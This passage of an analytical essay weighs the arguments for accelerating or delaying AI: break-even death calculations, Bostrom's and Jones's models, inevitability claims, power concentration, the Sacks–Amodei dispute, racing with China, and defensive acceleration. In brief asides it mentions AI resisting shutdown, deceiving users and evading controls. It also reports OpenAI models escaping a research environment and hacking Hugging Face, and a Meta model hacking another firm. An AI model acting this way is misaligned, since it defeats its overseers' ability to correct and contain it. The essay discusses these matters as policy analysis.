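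He is right that software has no evolved instincts, but the arguments he was answering mostly don't depend on it having them. The people making those arguments worry that developers will train a system to pursue goals, get the goals slightly wrong, and find that the system resists correction because being switched off would stop it from achieving those goals. They also worry about what people might do with a system that stays under control.

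By June 2026 Andreessen's emphasis had moved. In *Beyond P(doom)*, a conversation with Navin Girishankar (2026) of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, he said that AI's largest economic effects were still to come. ("P(doom)" is slang for someone's estimate of the chance that AI causes a catastrophe.) He attributed many of the biggest barriers to institutions, meaning regulation, policy choices and a shortage of infrastructure. a16z's summary covers competition with China, export controls, data centres, energy and the government's role in fostering innovation, but it doesn't mention murder, and it mentions doom only in the title.

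He seems to have changed his topic more than his views. He already wanted a technologically strong America in 2023, and a16z reissued Horowitz and Andreessen's (2023) podcast about the manifesto on 1 January 2026. But the remark about institutions matters for the argument about deaths, because if hospitals and regulators are holding medicine back, slower progress in AI models may cause fewer deaths than he used to say.

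### The break-even sum

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), puts the world's deaths at 170,000 a day. That is about 62 million a year, out of some 8.3 billion people. Suppose AI would prevent half of these deaths once it arrived. A year's delay would then cost 31 million lives. Extinction would cost 8.3 billion, so the delay pays for itself if it lowers the chance of extinction by at least

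31 million / 8.3 billion ≈ 0.0037

or about 0.37 percentage points. If AI would prevent only 5% of deaths, a year's delay costs 3.1 million lives and the break-even figure is about 0.04 points.

These numbers are small, but that alone doesn't justify delay. Whether a year's delay is worth it depends on how much it would lower the risk, not just on how high the risk is. If the chance of extinction is 10% and a year of extra safety work removes a tenth of it, the delay lowers the risk by one percentage point and is easily worth it. If the chance is 1%, the same work lowers it by only 0.1 points, which is too little if AI would prevent half of all deaths but enough if it would prevent 5%. If nobody learns anything from the extra year, the delay isn't worth it at any level of risk.

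The answer also depends on what one counts:

| Assumption | Fall in extinction risk that justifies a one-year delay |
|---|---|
| AI would prevent nearly all deaths | 0.75 points |
| AI would prevent half of deaths | 0.37 points |
| Half of deaths, counted in years of life | 0.09 points |
| Half of deaths, but the delay sets medicine back only three months | 0.09 points |
| AI would prevent 5% of deaths | 0.04 points |
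| Half of deaths, also counting 100 billion people born over the next 1,000 years | 0.03 points |

The row on years of life takes into account that most people who die are old. A better heart drug might give an 80-year-old another ten years, while extinction would take about 40 years from the average person alive. If AI also stopped ageing, though, the old would gain as many years as anyone else, and almost every death would be preventable. The break-even figure would then rise to match the top row.

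### Do future people count?

Including future generations can change the sum more than anything else. In his 2003 essay *Astronomical Waste*, Bostrom argued that a civilisation that spread through space could support far more than 10²³ lives. With that number in the sum, the break-even figure falls to less than a trillionth of a percentage point, and the deaths of people alive today hardly affect the result.

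In *Why I reject the longtermist argument against accelerating AI* (2026), Matthew Barnett says he thinks a calculation that gives that answer must have gone wrong somewhere. Barnett has a stake in the matter because he co-founded Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, but his essay is among the most careful defences of acceleration. He says that nobody can predict the effects of a policy over billions of years, and that people rightly ignore such predictions when they argue about housing or war.

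He also denies that AI threatens the distant future in the way an asteroid does. An asteroid could leave a dead planet, whereas AI systems that killed everyone would presumably survive and build their own civilisation. This "catastrophe of replacement" would be terrible for the eight billion people it killed, but it wouldn't leave the universe empty.

The point about prediction is weaker than it looks, because an extinct species will certainly still be extinct in a thousand years, even if we can't easily predict what a housing law will do over that time. Barnett accepts this for the asteroid, so his argument depends mostly on the idea that machines would replace us. That idea works only if the machines' lives would be worth something, and nobody knows whether they would be conscious. Barnett thinks doubts about their consciousness are confused. Even if he is right, people might reasonably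 care whether their own great-grandchildren exist, not just whether someone does.

Leaving aside the distant future, Barnett would accept a one-year delay to AI that cut the chance of extinction by ten percentage points, but not a ten-year delay that cut it by one point, because he says nearly a billion people would die in the meantime. His figure is too high. At today's rate about 620 million people die in a decade, and AI wouldn't save them all. One percentage point of extinction risk equals 83 million expected deaths, so he is right to refuse the ten-year delay if AI would prevent more than about 13% of the decade's deaths. If AI would prevent only 5%, the delay would be worth accepting.

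Barnett sides with acceleration mainly because he thinks extinction is very unlikely and delay would barely reduce the risk. Aeroplanes, lifts and anaesthesia became safe because people used them, saw what went wrong and fixed it. He expects the same of AI, and notes that language models have become more reliable as companies released them. A commenter on the essay, titotal, agrees that people learn from using a technology but points out that they adapt more easily when change is gradual. Barnett's examples are therefore a good argument against stopping AI altogether, but less clearly an argument for speeding it up.

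### Bostrom's risky operation

Bostrom is an unlikely ally for accelerationists, since his 2014 book *Superintelligence* did much to make people worry about AI. In the 2026 paper, he explicitly sets aside future generations and asks only what would be best for people who are already alive. He compares building superintelligence to a dangerous operation that a patient with a fatal heart condition is considering, and rejects the comparison to Russian roulette.

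In his simplest model, people alive today have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence gave everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old for good, they could expect about 1,400 years. With x as the chance that it kills everybody, building it at once raises life expectancy if

(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40

which holds for any x below about 97%. If it would add only 20 years to people's lives, the limit is 33%.

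Bostrom notes that few people would flip a coin between doubling their remaining life and dying on the spot, and he doesn't recommend accepting a 97% risk. He also models cases in which waiting makes AI safer. In one, the risk falls by a tenth each year. If it starts at 5%, the best policy is to launch immediately. If it starts at 20%, the best policy is to wait eight months, and at 50%, more than nine years.

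But the eight-month figure depends on Bostrom's simplifying assumption that everyone has the same chance of dying each year. To get a life expectancy of 40 years, he has to set that chance at 1 in 40, or 2.5%. In reality, about 62 million of the world's 8.3 billion people die each year, or about 0.75%, because most people are fairly young and will die decades from now. A year's wait in his model therefore causes more than three times as many deaths as it would in reality. With the real death rate and nothing else changed, his formula gives a wait of about eleven years, by which time the risk would have fallen to about 6%.

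The break-even calculation gives the same result. When the risk is 20%, a year of work lowers it by two percentage points, far more than the 0.75 needed to justify the wait. The 97% and 33% limits do not change, because they depend only on life expectancy.

Bostrom's advice is "swift to harbor, slow to berth". He wants developers to move quickly until they have a system that could become superintelligent, and then perhaps pause before they deploy it widely, because researchers can learn more from the real system than from earlier, weaker ones. In his scenarios, the risk falls by 70% a year for the first few months of the pause and 25% a year for the year after that, with slower progress later. For a system that begins with a 20% risk, the best pause ranges from nothing to about 16 months. But he chose those rates to illustrate the idea, and nobody has measured them.

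He also lists ways a pause could backfire. Work might move to less careful countries or to the military, computer hardware might pile up and cause a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the pause ended, or a temporary ban might become permanent. He says his analysis doesn't by itself support any particular policy. His position differs greatly from the manifesto's, which is that "any deceleration" is wrong.

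On his website, Bostrom writes that "it becomes clear" that people will live longer on average if superintelligence comes reasonably soon. The version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* on the forum LessWrong uses "plausible" instead of "clear", and the paper's models support only the weaker claim.

The surgical comparison is also flawed because a patient decides about his own operation, while a handful of companies would be deciding about superintelligence for everybody. Bostrom acknowledges that the old, the sick and the poor, who have less to lose and less time to wait, should generally prefer an earlier launch than the young and comfortable. An average over all of them can't show that a healthy 20-year-old would agree to the launch.

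### Jones on growth and risk

Bostrom's calculations are about length of life, whereas the economist Charles Jones begins with money in *The A.I. Dilemma* (2023). He asks how long a society should keep using AI if it raises economic growth to 10% a year, about five times the American average since the nineteenth century, but each year of use carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He calls the risk figure "completely made up".

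In his model it should continue for as long as

value of a year of life / yearly consumption ≤ growth rate / yearly risk

Americans today value a year of life at roughly $250,000 and consume about $40,000 a year, so the left side is about 6, while the right side is 10. The left side rises as people get richer, because they have more to lose and less use for extra money. How fast it rises depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its appeal, which economists describe with a number called γ (gamma). It is higher for people who are more averse to risk.

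| γ | Best time to use AI | Growth in consumption | Total risk of extinction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 years | 55-fold | 33% |
| 2 | 4.5 years | 57% | 4% |
| 3 | 2.4 years | 27% | 2% |

When γ is 1, each doubling of consumption adds the same amount of satisfaction, and it makes sense to run a one-in-three risk of extinction to become 55 times richer. When γ is 2, satisfaction has an upper limit. On Jones's numbers, an average American's life today is worth 6 units and a life of infinite wealth 7, so nobody should accept more than a one-in-seven chance of dying for infinite wealth, even if AI could deliver it overnight. If the yearly risk is 2% instead of 1%, the right side of the rule falls to 5, and in all three cases society should never switch the AI on.

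So growth alone is a poor reason for people in rich countries to risk extinction, unless they are unusually fond of risk. The result changes if AI also saves lives, because extra years of life lose their value more slowly than extra consumption does. If AI halved death rates, even people with a γ of 3 would accept an extinction risk of about 25%. Andreessen writes far more about abundance than about deaths, but if Jones is right, the argument depends mostly on the deaths AI could prevent.

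Jones's model also implies that the rich should be more cautious than the poor, since they already have most of what money can buy. Andreessen and other billionaires who campaign for speed don't fit this pattern. Perhaps founders like risk more than most people do.

In the basic model, waiting has no benefit because a pause doesn't make the AI safer. *‘The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk’* (Houlden, 2024) extends the model to allow for safety progress. In August 2025, Houlden reported an error in his code. The corrected version shows that a pause is the best choice in some cases where he had previously found it was not.

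### Would medicine have to wait?

All these calculations are based on the assumption that slowing frontier models would slow medicine. Guy Raveh, another commenter on Barnett's essay, doubts this. He points out that much of AI's contribution to science so far has come from specialised tools such as AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. In principle, people could speed up such tools while slowing general-purpose models.

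Barnett replied that AlphaFold will matter much less than AI agents that can do many kinds of human work. He argues that medical progress depends on whole industries. More money for medical research in 1925 wouldn't have produced MRI scanners, he says, partly because nobody could yet liquefy helium on a large scale. He thinks AI agents are risky for the same reason they are useful, so no one can have the benefits without the danger.

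That is a serious objection to any plan that relies on medical AI alone. But the MRI example also suggests that better AI models won't be enough, because factories, hospitals and clinical trials take time too. Bostrom similarly doubts that AI just short of superintelligence would cut death rates quickly, since new treatments have to go through long trials and then reach billions of people.

Delay can do harm even when clinical trials are slow. If AI finds a drug a year later, patients get it a year later, whether the trial takes two years or ten. But where researchers already have more promising drugs than hospitals can test, finding another one sooner saves nobody until a hospital has room to test it. The harm from delay therefore depends partly on where these backlogs are, and it may differ from one disease to another.

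The argument also depends on what people want to delay. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had organised the 2023 pause letter, published a statement calling for a ban on superintelligence until it is safe. In *New Statement Calls For Not Building Superintelligence For Now*, the writer Zvi Mowshowitz points out that the signatories weren't asking anyone to stop building ordinary AI. He adds that the statement's loudest opponents tend to think superintelligence is still years away. If they are right, a sensible version of the ban would delay very little until then.

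### Is anybody against saving lives?

Several journalists accused Andreessen of attacking views that hardly anyone holds. 404 Media said he was "fighting a strawman", since most reasonable people like technology in general. A columnist for Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone seriously wanted to slow down AI in science and medicine, and also asked about the lives that AI might end. Pethokoukis, who interviewed Andreessen for *My long read Q&A with Marc Andreessen on the importance of techno-optimism*, read the manifesto more kindly, as a case for believing that innovation and growth improve people's lives. According to Axios' *Marc Andreessen's AI manifesto hurts his own cause* (2023), the passage on saving lives could have made a powerful argument if Andreessen had stopped there.

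The charge is only partly fair. He does attribute to fashionable elites a "nihilistic wish" for fewer people and more suffering, and it is hard to think of many who would admit to one. But the Fortune columnist granted that a few people do take a wholly negative view, and named Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, who sees no good use for generative AI.

The charge that Andreessen invented his opponents is also out of date. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, two of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, now want a worldwide ban on advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into better algorithms. A ban that broad would probably delay some medicine. In a poll that the Future of Life Institute released with its statement, 64% of Americans said nobody should develop superintelligence until scientists agree it is safe and controllable. The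 institute campaigns for restraint, so the exact percentage deserves some caution.

Yudkowsky and Soares can still answer him by counting lives, as he does. They think superintelligence would almost certainly kill everyone, and if they are right, a ban would prevent far more deaths than it would cause.

### Facts that would move each side

An accelerationist who cares about deaths should accept a delay if a year of safety work would make AI much safer. Researchers could test this on a small scale by holding back a capable model for some months, working on its safety, and measuring how often it still deceives users or evades controls. A large and lasting improvement would support delay, especially if the model also behaved well in situations it hadn't been trained for. If most faults became apparent only after release, that would support Barnett's view of how technologies become safe.

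Delay would be harder to defend if frontier models were already lowering death rates. Evidence of this might be a rise in the share of new drugs that pass their trials, or a fall in deaths from a particular disease in places where doctors and researchers had the newest models, compared with similar places that didn't. A list of promising molecules would not be enough. But if specialised tools did just as well, slowing general-purpose models would do less harm.

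Both sides would also have to know whether a delay in one country or company delays AI at all, or just lets someone else take the lead. Such facts will not settle how much people not yet born should count. Someone who gives them even modest weight can justify a year's delay with a tenth of the safety gain Barnett would require.

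## The argument that control is futile or concentrates power

If slowing AI in one place only moves the work elsewhere, the delay leads to deaths without improving safety. Some accelerationists base their case on concerns like this, which don't depend on thermodynamics or much optimism about what AI will bring. They argue that nobody can hold back a technology whose time has come, that safety rules would leave the most powerful AI to a few companies and the state, or that limits at home would let China take the lead.

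### Is the future of AI already written?

The founders of Mechanize, Barnett's start-up, make the boldest of these claims. *The future of AI is already written* (Barnett, Besiroglu and Erdil, 2025) compares humanity to a stream running into a valley, where barriers can only delay the water. In their view, humanity will develop roughly the same technologies in roughly the same order whatever anyone chooses, so AI that replaces human workers altogether is bound to come. They argue that people can decide only whether to hasten it or leave that to others.

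The argument begins with inventions that several people made at about the same time. Charles Martin Hall in the United States and Paul Héroult in France independently discovered today's method of smelting aluminium in 1886. Hans von Ohain reportedly ran a jet engine in Germany in March 1937, and Frank Whittle ran his in Britain in April. Lawyers for Alexander Graham Bell and Elisha Gray filed papers for almost the same telephone on the same day in 1876. The sociologist Robert Merton thought multiple discoveries were the normal pattern in science and one-off discoveries needed special explanation.

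Whole societies converge too. After more than 10,000 years apart, the Aztecs and the Spanish both had irrigation, street grids, currency, tax officials and standing armies. Barnett and colleagues conclude that there is often only one efficient way to solve a problem, and that people find it soon after it becomes possible. OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022, and they estimate that enough computing power to do so first became available around 2020.

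They also list failed attempts at control. Catholic monarchs licensed and censored the printing press, and Protestantism grew anyway. Britain banned exports of industrial machinery in the early nineteenth century, and smugglers took the designs abroad. In the 1990s the American government classed strong encryption as a munition, but its controls collapsed within five years as the software spread over the internet. They say countries could easily restrict nuclear power, an apparent counter-example, because coal and gas do the same job. Many countries built nuclear weapons, which had no substitute.

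Simultaneous invention shows that individual inventors are easy to replace. Without Bell, the telephone would have come from Gray. A single AI company that stops work likewise probably delays very little while its rivals carry on. But nobody was trying to stop the telephone, so cases like it don't show what would happen under a safety law, which would bind all the competitors in a country at once. A list of inventions also leaves out anything people could have made but didn't.

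In *Technocalvinism*, Luke Drago, co-founder of the start-up Workshop Labs, looks for such gaps. Mechanize's founders cite the wheel as something separate civilisations developed independently, but the Aztecs put wheels on toys and never on carts. Some historians blame a lack of animals to pull them. Drago replies that people could have pushed barrows, and that the Incas had llamas, which they used as pack animals. The ancient Greeks built a geared machine for tracking the heavens in the second century BC, and nobody made anything as complex again for some 1,500 years. So people can leave a good idea unused for a long time. None of these societies seems to have done so out of caution, though, so they are weak precedents for restraining AI on purpose.

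Katja Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, gives better examples in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022), which lists valuable technologies that people held back because of worries about safety or ethics. Early researchers on recombinant DNA organised a moratorium on their own work and then agreed which experiments to prohibit. Hardly anyone pursues human cloning or the genetic editing of babies, and China imprisoned a man who tried the latter. American regulators banned human trials of vaccines against strep A from the 1970s to the 2000s, while the disease killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The vaccine ban shows that people can hold back something valuable for 30 years, but it is an awkward example for her side because it also shows that they can be badly wrong to do so.

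Mechanize's founders answer most of this list by saying that control fails when a technology gives whoever adopts it a quick and overwhelming economic or military advantage. Cloning would take decades to produce benefits, and a strep vaccine doesn't let one country dominate another. Drago objects that they have narrowed a claim that was originally about technology in general. He also calls the narrower claim unfalsifiable, because they can always say that a technology people did without wouldn't have given such an advantage.

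That is a little harsh, since one can judge how decisive a technology is before knowing whether people adopted it, and both sides would agree that nuclear weapons are decisive. Nine countries have them. In 1963 President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. Treaties, inspections and diplomatic pressure probably kept the bomb from many countries that could have built it, though they didn't eliminate it, and nobody has used one in war since 1945. Many supporters of AI rules would be happy with a similar result.

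The encryption controls give good reason to doubt that anyone could recall open weights, but much less reason to doubt that a government could inspect large training runs. Once a company has published a model's weights, one person can copy and hide them, just as with an encryption program. Training a frontier model, however, takes enormous data centres full of specialised chips, which are about as hard to hide as a uranium enrichment plant.

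The essay concedes that "delaying or regulating" the use of a technology may be possible, and denies only that humanity can forgo it. It then argues that people should hurry, and ends with a job advert for engineers who want to help "accelerate the inevitable". But if engineers can bring full automation forward, other people can presumably delay it. Barnett himself counts the lives that would be lost to a delay, so he can hardly say that the date doesn't matter. Grace suspects that people often treat a temporary delay as if it were no delay at all.

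Inevitability also doesn't make the result good. The blogger keller, who is more of a technological determinist than most people, still complains in *Water Above the Ocean* that the essay spends only a paragraph and a half on why a fully automated world would be pleasant to live in.

If Mechanize's founders are right, they have a case against permanent bans and against hoping that AI will always remain an assistant to human workers, but not against safety tests or standards. Cars were probably inevitable too, but people still had to choose to put seat belts in them.

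### Who should have powerful AI?

People who worry about concentrated power usually think that choices matter a great deal. *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment*, a 2023 essay on the website fast.ai, was early to argue that if the law restricts access to powerful models, only groups with the money to train them or the ruthlessness to steal them will have any, and that these groups might become stronger than any state. In *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier*, Ben Brooks (2025) calls the likely outcome "digital feudalism", because people would depend on services, mainly the big companies' closed models, that they can't inspect, adapt or control. Andreessen went furthest, describing the regulation of AI as "the foundation of a new totalitarianism" (quoted in Hays (2024), *The CEO of Anthropic blasts VC Marc Andreessen’s argument*).

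The engineer George Hotz states the argument most plainly. He became known for hacking the iPhone and later founded comma.ai, which works on self-driving cars. In a June 2023 conversation with the podcaster Lex Fridman, which Fridman published as *Transcript for George Hotz*, he called intelligence dangerous in people and machines alike. He expects AI to destroy "everything we call society", though not the human species. He dismissed the idea of a machine that rebels on its own as B-movie material. He fears people who use AI to manipulate and dominate others, and he thinks such people tend to end up in charge.

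He said he could respect someone who thinks nobody should have powerful AI, just as he could respect someone who thinks nobody should have guns, but he couldn't respect the view that only trusted authorities should have AI. He argued that giving AI to a few people risks picking bad ones, whereas the good will outnumber the bad if everybody has it. He added that a personal AI could then protect its owner by filtering out propaganda and advertising.

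Hotz reckoned from his time among hackers that about 95% of them were good. At that rate, a population of a million would have 950,000 good people and 50,000 bad ones. Those odds are excellent against propaganda, because a filter can work as fast as the messages arrive. They are much worse if one of the 50,000 uses AI to design a new virus, because the good people would need months to make and distribute a vaccine, however good their AI was. Hotz accepts this reasoning for nuclear weapons, since one bomb is no defence against another. His argument is therefore convincing for AI abilities that help defenders at least as much as attackers, but some AI abilities help attackers more.

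The writer Ramez Naam describes the same hope on a larger scale, contrasting a "Singleton" future, in which everyone's safety depends on the builders of one supreme AI getting it right, with a "Plural" one, in which billions of people with powerful AI keep one another in check. An objection to the plural version is that nobody knows how to enforce safeguards on open weights after their release, as pgasawa notes in *Unsafe AI or Consolidated Power*.

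Closed laboratories have accidents too. In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a controlled research environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models. The programmer antirez, who thinks AI may soon be very dangerous, cites this incident to argue that the first serious accident will probably happen inside a frontier laboratory, while staff are testing something new, and that open weights are the mildest of the risks. He may be right about the first accident, but a laboratory can still shut down its own model afterwards.

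Hotz told Fridman that companies should publish their model designs and fundamental breakthroughs but needn't publish the weights. He returned to the subject in a March 2026 blog post, *Closed Source AI = Neofeudalism*. According to AI Productivity's *George Hotz Argues Closed-Source AI Creates a New Feudal Class System*, he blames the way frontier laboratories are set up, not the people who run them. He wants several competing families of models, cheap hardware, AI that runs on its owner's machine, and a right to inspect and modify it. The reviewer was only partly persuaded, and pointed out that a customer can switch from ChatGPT to Claude in thirty seconds, while a serf couldn't change lords.

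### Sacks, Amodei and regulatory capture

In August 2026 the worry about concentration led to a public quarrel. David Sacks, a venture capitalist, had been the White House adviser on AI and cryptocurrency until March. Dario Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes Claude and is one of the firms asking for safety rules. Sacks had already accused Anthropic in October 2025 of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", as Pietsch (2025) reported in *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, found the attack "perplexing" and said the company agreed with the administration about many things, according to The Decoder's *Trump's AI advisor accuses Anthropic of "regulatory capture"*.

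The August round began on the podcast *All-In*, which Sacks co-hosts. The investor Gavin Baker said people he trusted had told him that Amodei thought Anthropic might one day be the only private company in the world. An Anthropic spokeswoman called this "complete and utter nonsense" (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'*). Sacks pointed out that Amodei himself hadn't denied it.

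Amodei replied to Baker in a post on X on 15 August. He called the choice between concentrating AI through regulation and distributing it widely a false one. He wrote that fair institutions can spread power, and compared them to courts, which may seem stuffy and elitist but protect vulnerable people better than a mob does. He said Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow the leading companies and help their smaller rivals, and cited two Californian measures that exempt companies below a certain size. SB 53, which Anthropic supported, has a threshold of $500 million. SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, had a lower threshold, and Anthropic objected to it. Amodei also favours tougher tests for frontier models than for less advanced ones.

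Amodei thinks AI inherently concentrates power. Models improve predictably with more data and computing power (the "scaling laws"), so whoever can afford the most chips tends to win. He said open weights help somewhat, but mostly shift power to the owners of the chips that run them.

Sacks answered with nine posts. He said that Amodei believes frontier AI is "too powerful to distribute", while he and his allies believe it is "too powerful to centralize". He called the agency Amodei wants a "DMV for AI", after the American driver-licensing offices known for their long queues. According to the Japanese site TechFeed, he also cited the economist George Stigler's account of regulatory capture, in which the public is too scattered to organise against the industry. He added that Anthropic had hired several of the Biden administration's AI officials.

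The exemptions are a good answer for small start-ups, although Amodei slightly overstates them. A company below SB 53's revenue threshold still has to publish a basic report if it trains a large enough model, and to tell the state about serious incidents. The exemptions are a weaker answer for medium-sized challengers. If complying with a law cost $20 million a year, Anthropic, whose sales were running at $65 billion a year in August, would spend about 0.03% of its revenue on compliance, while a rival with sales of $600 million would spend 3.3%.

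Rules based on a model's abilities instead of its maker's revenue avoid part of this problem, because a challenger with a weaker model has fewer requirements to meet. They may help the leaders in another way, though. A limit on how fast the best models improve would let challengers catch up, as Amodei says, but it would also keep them from overtaking, and a leading company might be content with that.

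So a rule can favour Anthropic even if Amodei is entirely sincere. His motives therefore matter less than Sacks suggests, and the details of the rule matter more. Sacks's allies also have interests at stake. Baker said that nearly every major company except Anthropic had signed Jensen Huang's letter supporting open models. Huang heads Nvidia, which sells chips to whoever runs the models. Mark Zuckerberg called concentration the biggest risk from AI in an essay that August, a few days after a model from his company, Meta, hacked another firm (Chan and Ortutay 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*).

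A lightly regulated market may not spread power by itself. A year earlier, in Axios' *David Sacks' "Goldilocks" scenario* (2025), Sacks was pleased that five American companies were competing vigorously at the frontier, which is a good reason to doubt that one firm will dominate. But if five companies control the best AI, everyone else still depends on them, and they reached that position before there was any licensing agency. Kahn makes a similar point about restaurants. San Francisco has more than 3,000 of them despite its food safety rules, and although big chains probably find the rules easier to follow, diners are better off with the rules. The comparison is slightly too favorable to regulation, because a restaurant costs far less to open than a frontier laboratory, so more people can always afford to try.

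Sacks accepts some restraints on AI companies. In September 2026, he told Anthropic and OpenAI that they were free to slow down. Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reports that Sacks objected to what the companies asked for in return. He accused them of wanting to suspend antitrust law so that they could "form a cartel", and to replace product liability, under which people harmed by a product can sue its maker, with an approval process. He thinks liability and market pressure already restrain the companies. The European Union is extending strict liability to standalone software from 9 December 2026.

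Liability has advantages over a licensing office. Companies don't have to wait for approval, and a court can't easily shut out a new competitor. But liability works only if the company can pay. The International Monetary Fund put the cost of the Covid pandemic at more than $12 trillion, and investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026. If an AI company helped to cause another pandemic, its victims could take everything it owned and recover less than a tenth of their losses. For harms on that scale, somebody has to check the model beforehand.

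The fear of concentration is a strong objection to laws that let only approved companies build powerful AI or that ban open weights, but not to all safety measures. Anyone who distrusts a handful of laboratories has good reason to want outsiders to test their models and the companies to report accidents. Andy Konwinski, who takes AI's dangers seriously, is nearly as uneasy as Sacks about a few firms deciding who can work at the frontier. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, proposes a shared research effort with enough money to compete, but doesn't ask for "openness at all costs". Noah (2026), in *There’s a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, likewise thinks it foolish to say that AI needs no regulation, but doesn't want Anthropic and OpenAI to design the rules.

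### Would restraint hand the lead to China?

Sacks also objects to an approval agency because China wouldn't have one. He had warned in January 2026 that too much "pessimism" could make America "lose the AI race" (Bove, 2026, *America could ‘lose the AI race’ because of too much ‘pessimism’*). In the August exchange he said that queues for testing would handicap the United States against a country that "will not adopt the same constraints". President Trump gave reporters much the same reason in September for rejecting a call by Amodei and other AI leaders to slow down, saying "Whoever wins AI, wins."

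Kahn replies that China already regulates AI, and that its rules on labelling data and identifying AI-generated content are stricter than America's. This shows that the Chinese government is willing to burden its own companies, but not that it would accept the limits Sacks has in mind, because a company can label all its output and still train a dangerous model. Kahn's more useful example is that the United States won the Cold War while keeping fairly strict rules on making and transporting nuclear material.

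China responded with hostility to the call for a slowdown. Its foreign ministry spokesman, Guo Jiakun, said that "fearmongering, confrontation and malicious competition" would disrupt the global governance of AI, as TechRadar reported in *Pacing The Frontier*. But Amodei's essay had called a Chinese lead a grave danger to the world, and few governments would welcome a proposal that included such a remark. Guo neither offered to slow down nor ruled it out.

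Grace doubts that the two countries are in an ordinary arms race. She imagines two players with 10 units each, who can either use 1 unit to build advanced AI or hold back. A player who builds alone takes the other's 10 units. If AI is harmless, building is always the better choice. If AI is certain to destroy everything, building is never worth it. At a 50% risk, each player does best by copying the other. If the rival builds, building loses 6 units on average and holding back loses 10. If the rival holds back, building loses 1 unit on average and holding back loses nothing.

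In this game, coming second is exactly as bad as extinction. That is an extreme assumption, and the results change if it is relaxed (with the winner still gaining whatever the loser loses):

| How bad it is to lose the race | Build whatever the rival does | Copy the rival | Hold back whatever the rival does |
|---|---|---|---|
| As bad as extinction | Risk below 45% | 45% to 90% | Above 90% |
| Half as bad | Below 27% | 27% to 80% | Above 80% |
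| A fifth as bad | Below 8% | 8% to 50% | Above 50% |

The payoffs are invented, but they show what the two sides disagree about. Someone who puts the risk at 1% should race in all three cases. Sacks is presumably in this group, since CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quotes him as saying that fear of AI was "becoming a panic". Someone who puts it at 10%, and thinks a Chinese lead would be bad but much better than extinction, should want both countries to hold back, but would still race if China did. John Strand, who owns a security company, pointed out to TechRadar that slowing down works only if each side believes the other will slow down too.

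Grace also built a more detailed model, in which each side divides its effort between speed and safety. In one example, unsafe AI has a 7% chance of causing doom, the opponent spends nothing on safety, and half of what one side learns about safety also helps the other. The best policy is to work only on safety, even though this guarantees losing the race, because it makes the winner's system much safer. This runs counter to the usual claim that a careful country must win in order to keep everyone safe, but the result depends on the rival actually using the research, and Grace says that the models are crude.

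She adds that countries with very different cultures have adopted similar limits on practices such as human cloning without much explicit coordination. And if China is the only reason America would not accept limits, China is in an excellent position to propose them.

The China argument also conflicts with the case for giving AI to everybody, although Sacks makes both. When an American company publishes a model's weights, Chinese laboratories can download them the same day. An accelerationist could reply that the world will build on somebody's free models, so it had better be American ones. That may be true, but releasing the weights still gives up some of the lead that the China argument is supposed to protect.

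Rivalry with China is a serious argument against a long halt that binds only one country, but a weak one against a short test. A two-week delay, like OpenAI's pause of parts of its training after the Hugging Face incident, could decide the race only if the two countries were almost level. Some safety rules, such as requiring laboratories to protect their model weights from foreign spies, would even help America stay ahead.

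## Speed with limits: defensive acceleration and pacing

Some people want rapid technological progress as much as Andreessen and Verdon do, but think somebody has to steer it. Buterin wants inventors to build protective technologies before the dangerous ones arrive. Many people at AI companies want to be able to slow their own research temporarily, which they call pacing, if it starts moving faster than they can keep up with.

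### Building the defences first

Hotz's well-meaning majority would probably react too late to an engineered virus. Buterin's defensive acceleration, or d/acc, is meant to have the protection ready in advance. He proposed it in November 2023, six weeks after Andreessen's manifesto. The "d" stands for defensive, decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means speeding up some technologies relative to others.

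In *d/acc: one year later*, Buterin (2025) gives two tests for which technologies to speed up. A technology should help people protect themselves more than it helps them do harm, and it should spread power instead of gathering it in a small elite that decides for everyone. His examples include open-source vaccines, cleaner indoor air and Community Notes, the system on X that lets users attach corrections to misleading posts. The page for Devcon's *d/acc closing panel* (2024) describes a summit that also covered longevity, decentralised AI and physical resilience.

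Air filtration and ventilation show how technology can favour defence. Suppose each person with a new virus infects three others. If filters and ventilation prevent 70% of those infections, each case leads to 0.9 new ones and the outbreak dies out. The filters work even if nobody has identified the virus, and nobody can use a filter to start a pandemic. Community Notes is a better example of how technology can spread power. X shows a note only if people who usually disagree rate it helpful, so no editor at the company has to decide what is true.

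Buterin prefers the way people were protected in Switzerland or Zomia to defense by a strong central authority, such as a medieval lord with a castle. Zomia is the highland region of South-East Asia where people long lived beyond the reach of states. On the podcast 80,000 Hours, he gave a mathematical reason for worrying about whoever is ahead in AI. The ratios of power between AI systems stay the same if they all grow exponentially, but the leader pulls away if the growth rate itself rises.

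To see why, imagine that one company, the follower, repeats everything the leader does, six months later. If the leader's AI doubles in power every year, it is always about 1.4 times as powerful as the follower's. Suppose instead that the first doubling takes a year and each later one takes half as long as the one before. The leader's AI is then 1.4 times as powerful as the follower's after 12 months, 2 times after 18, 2.8 times after 21 and 4.8 times after 22 and a half, although the follower is never more than six months behind.

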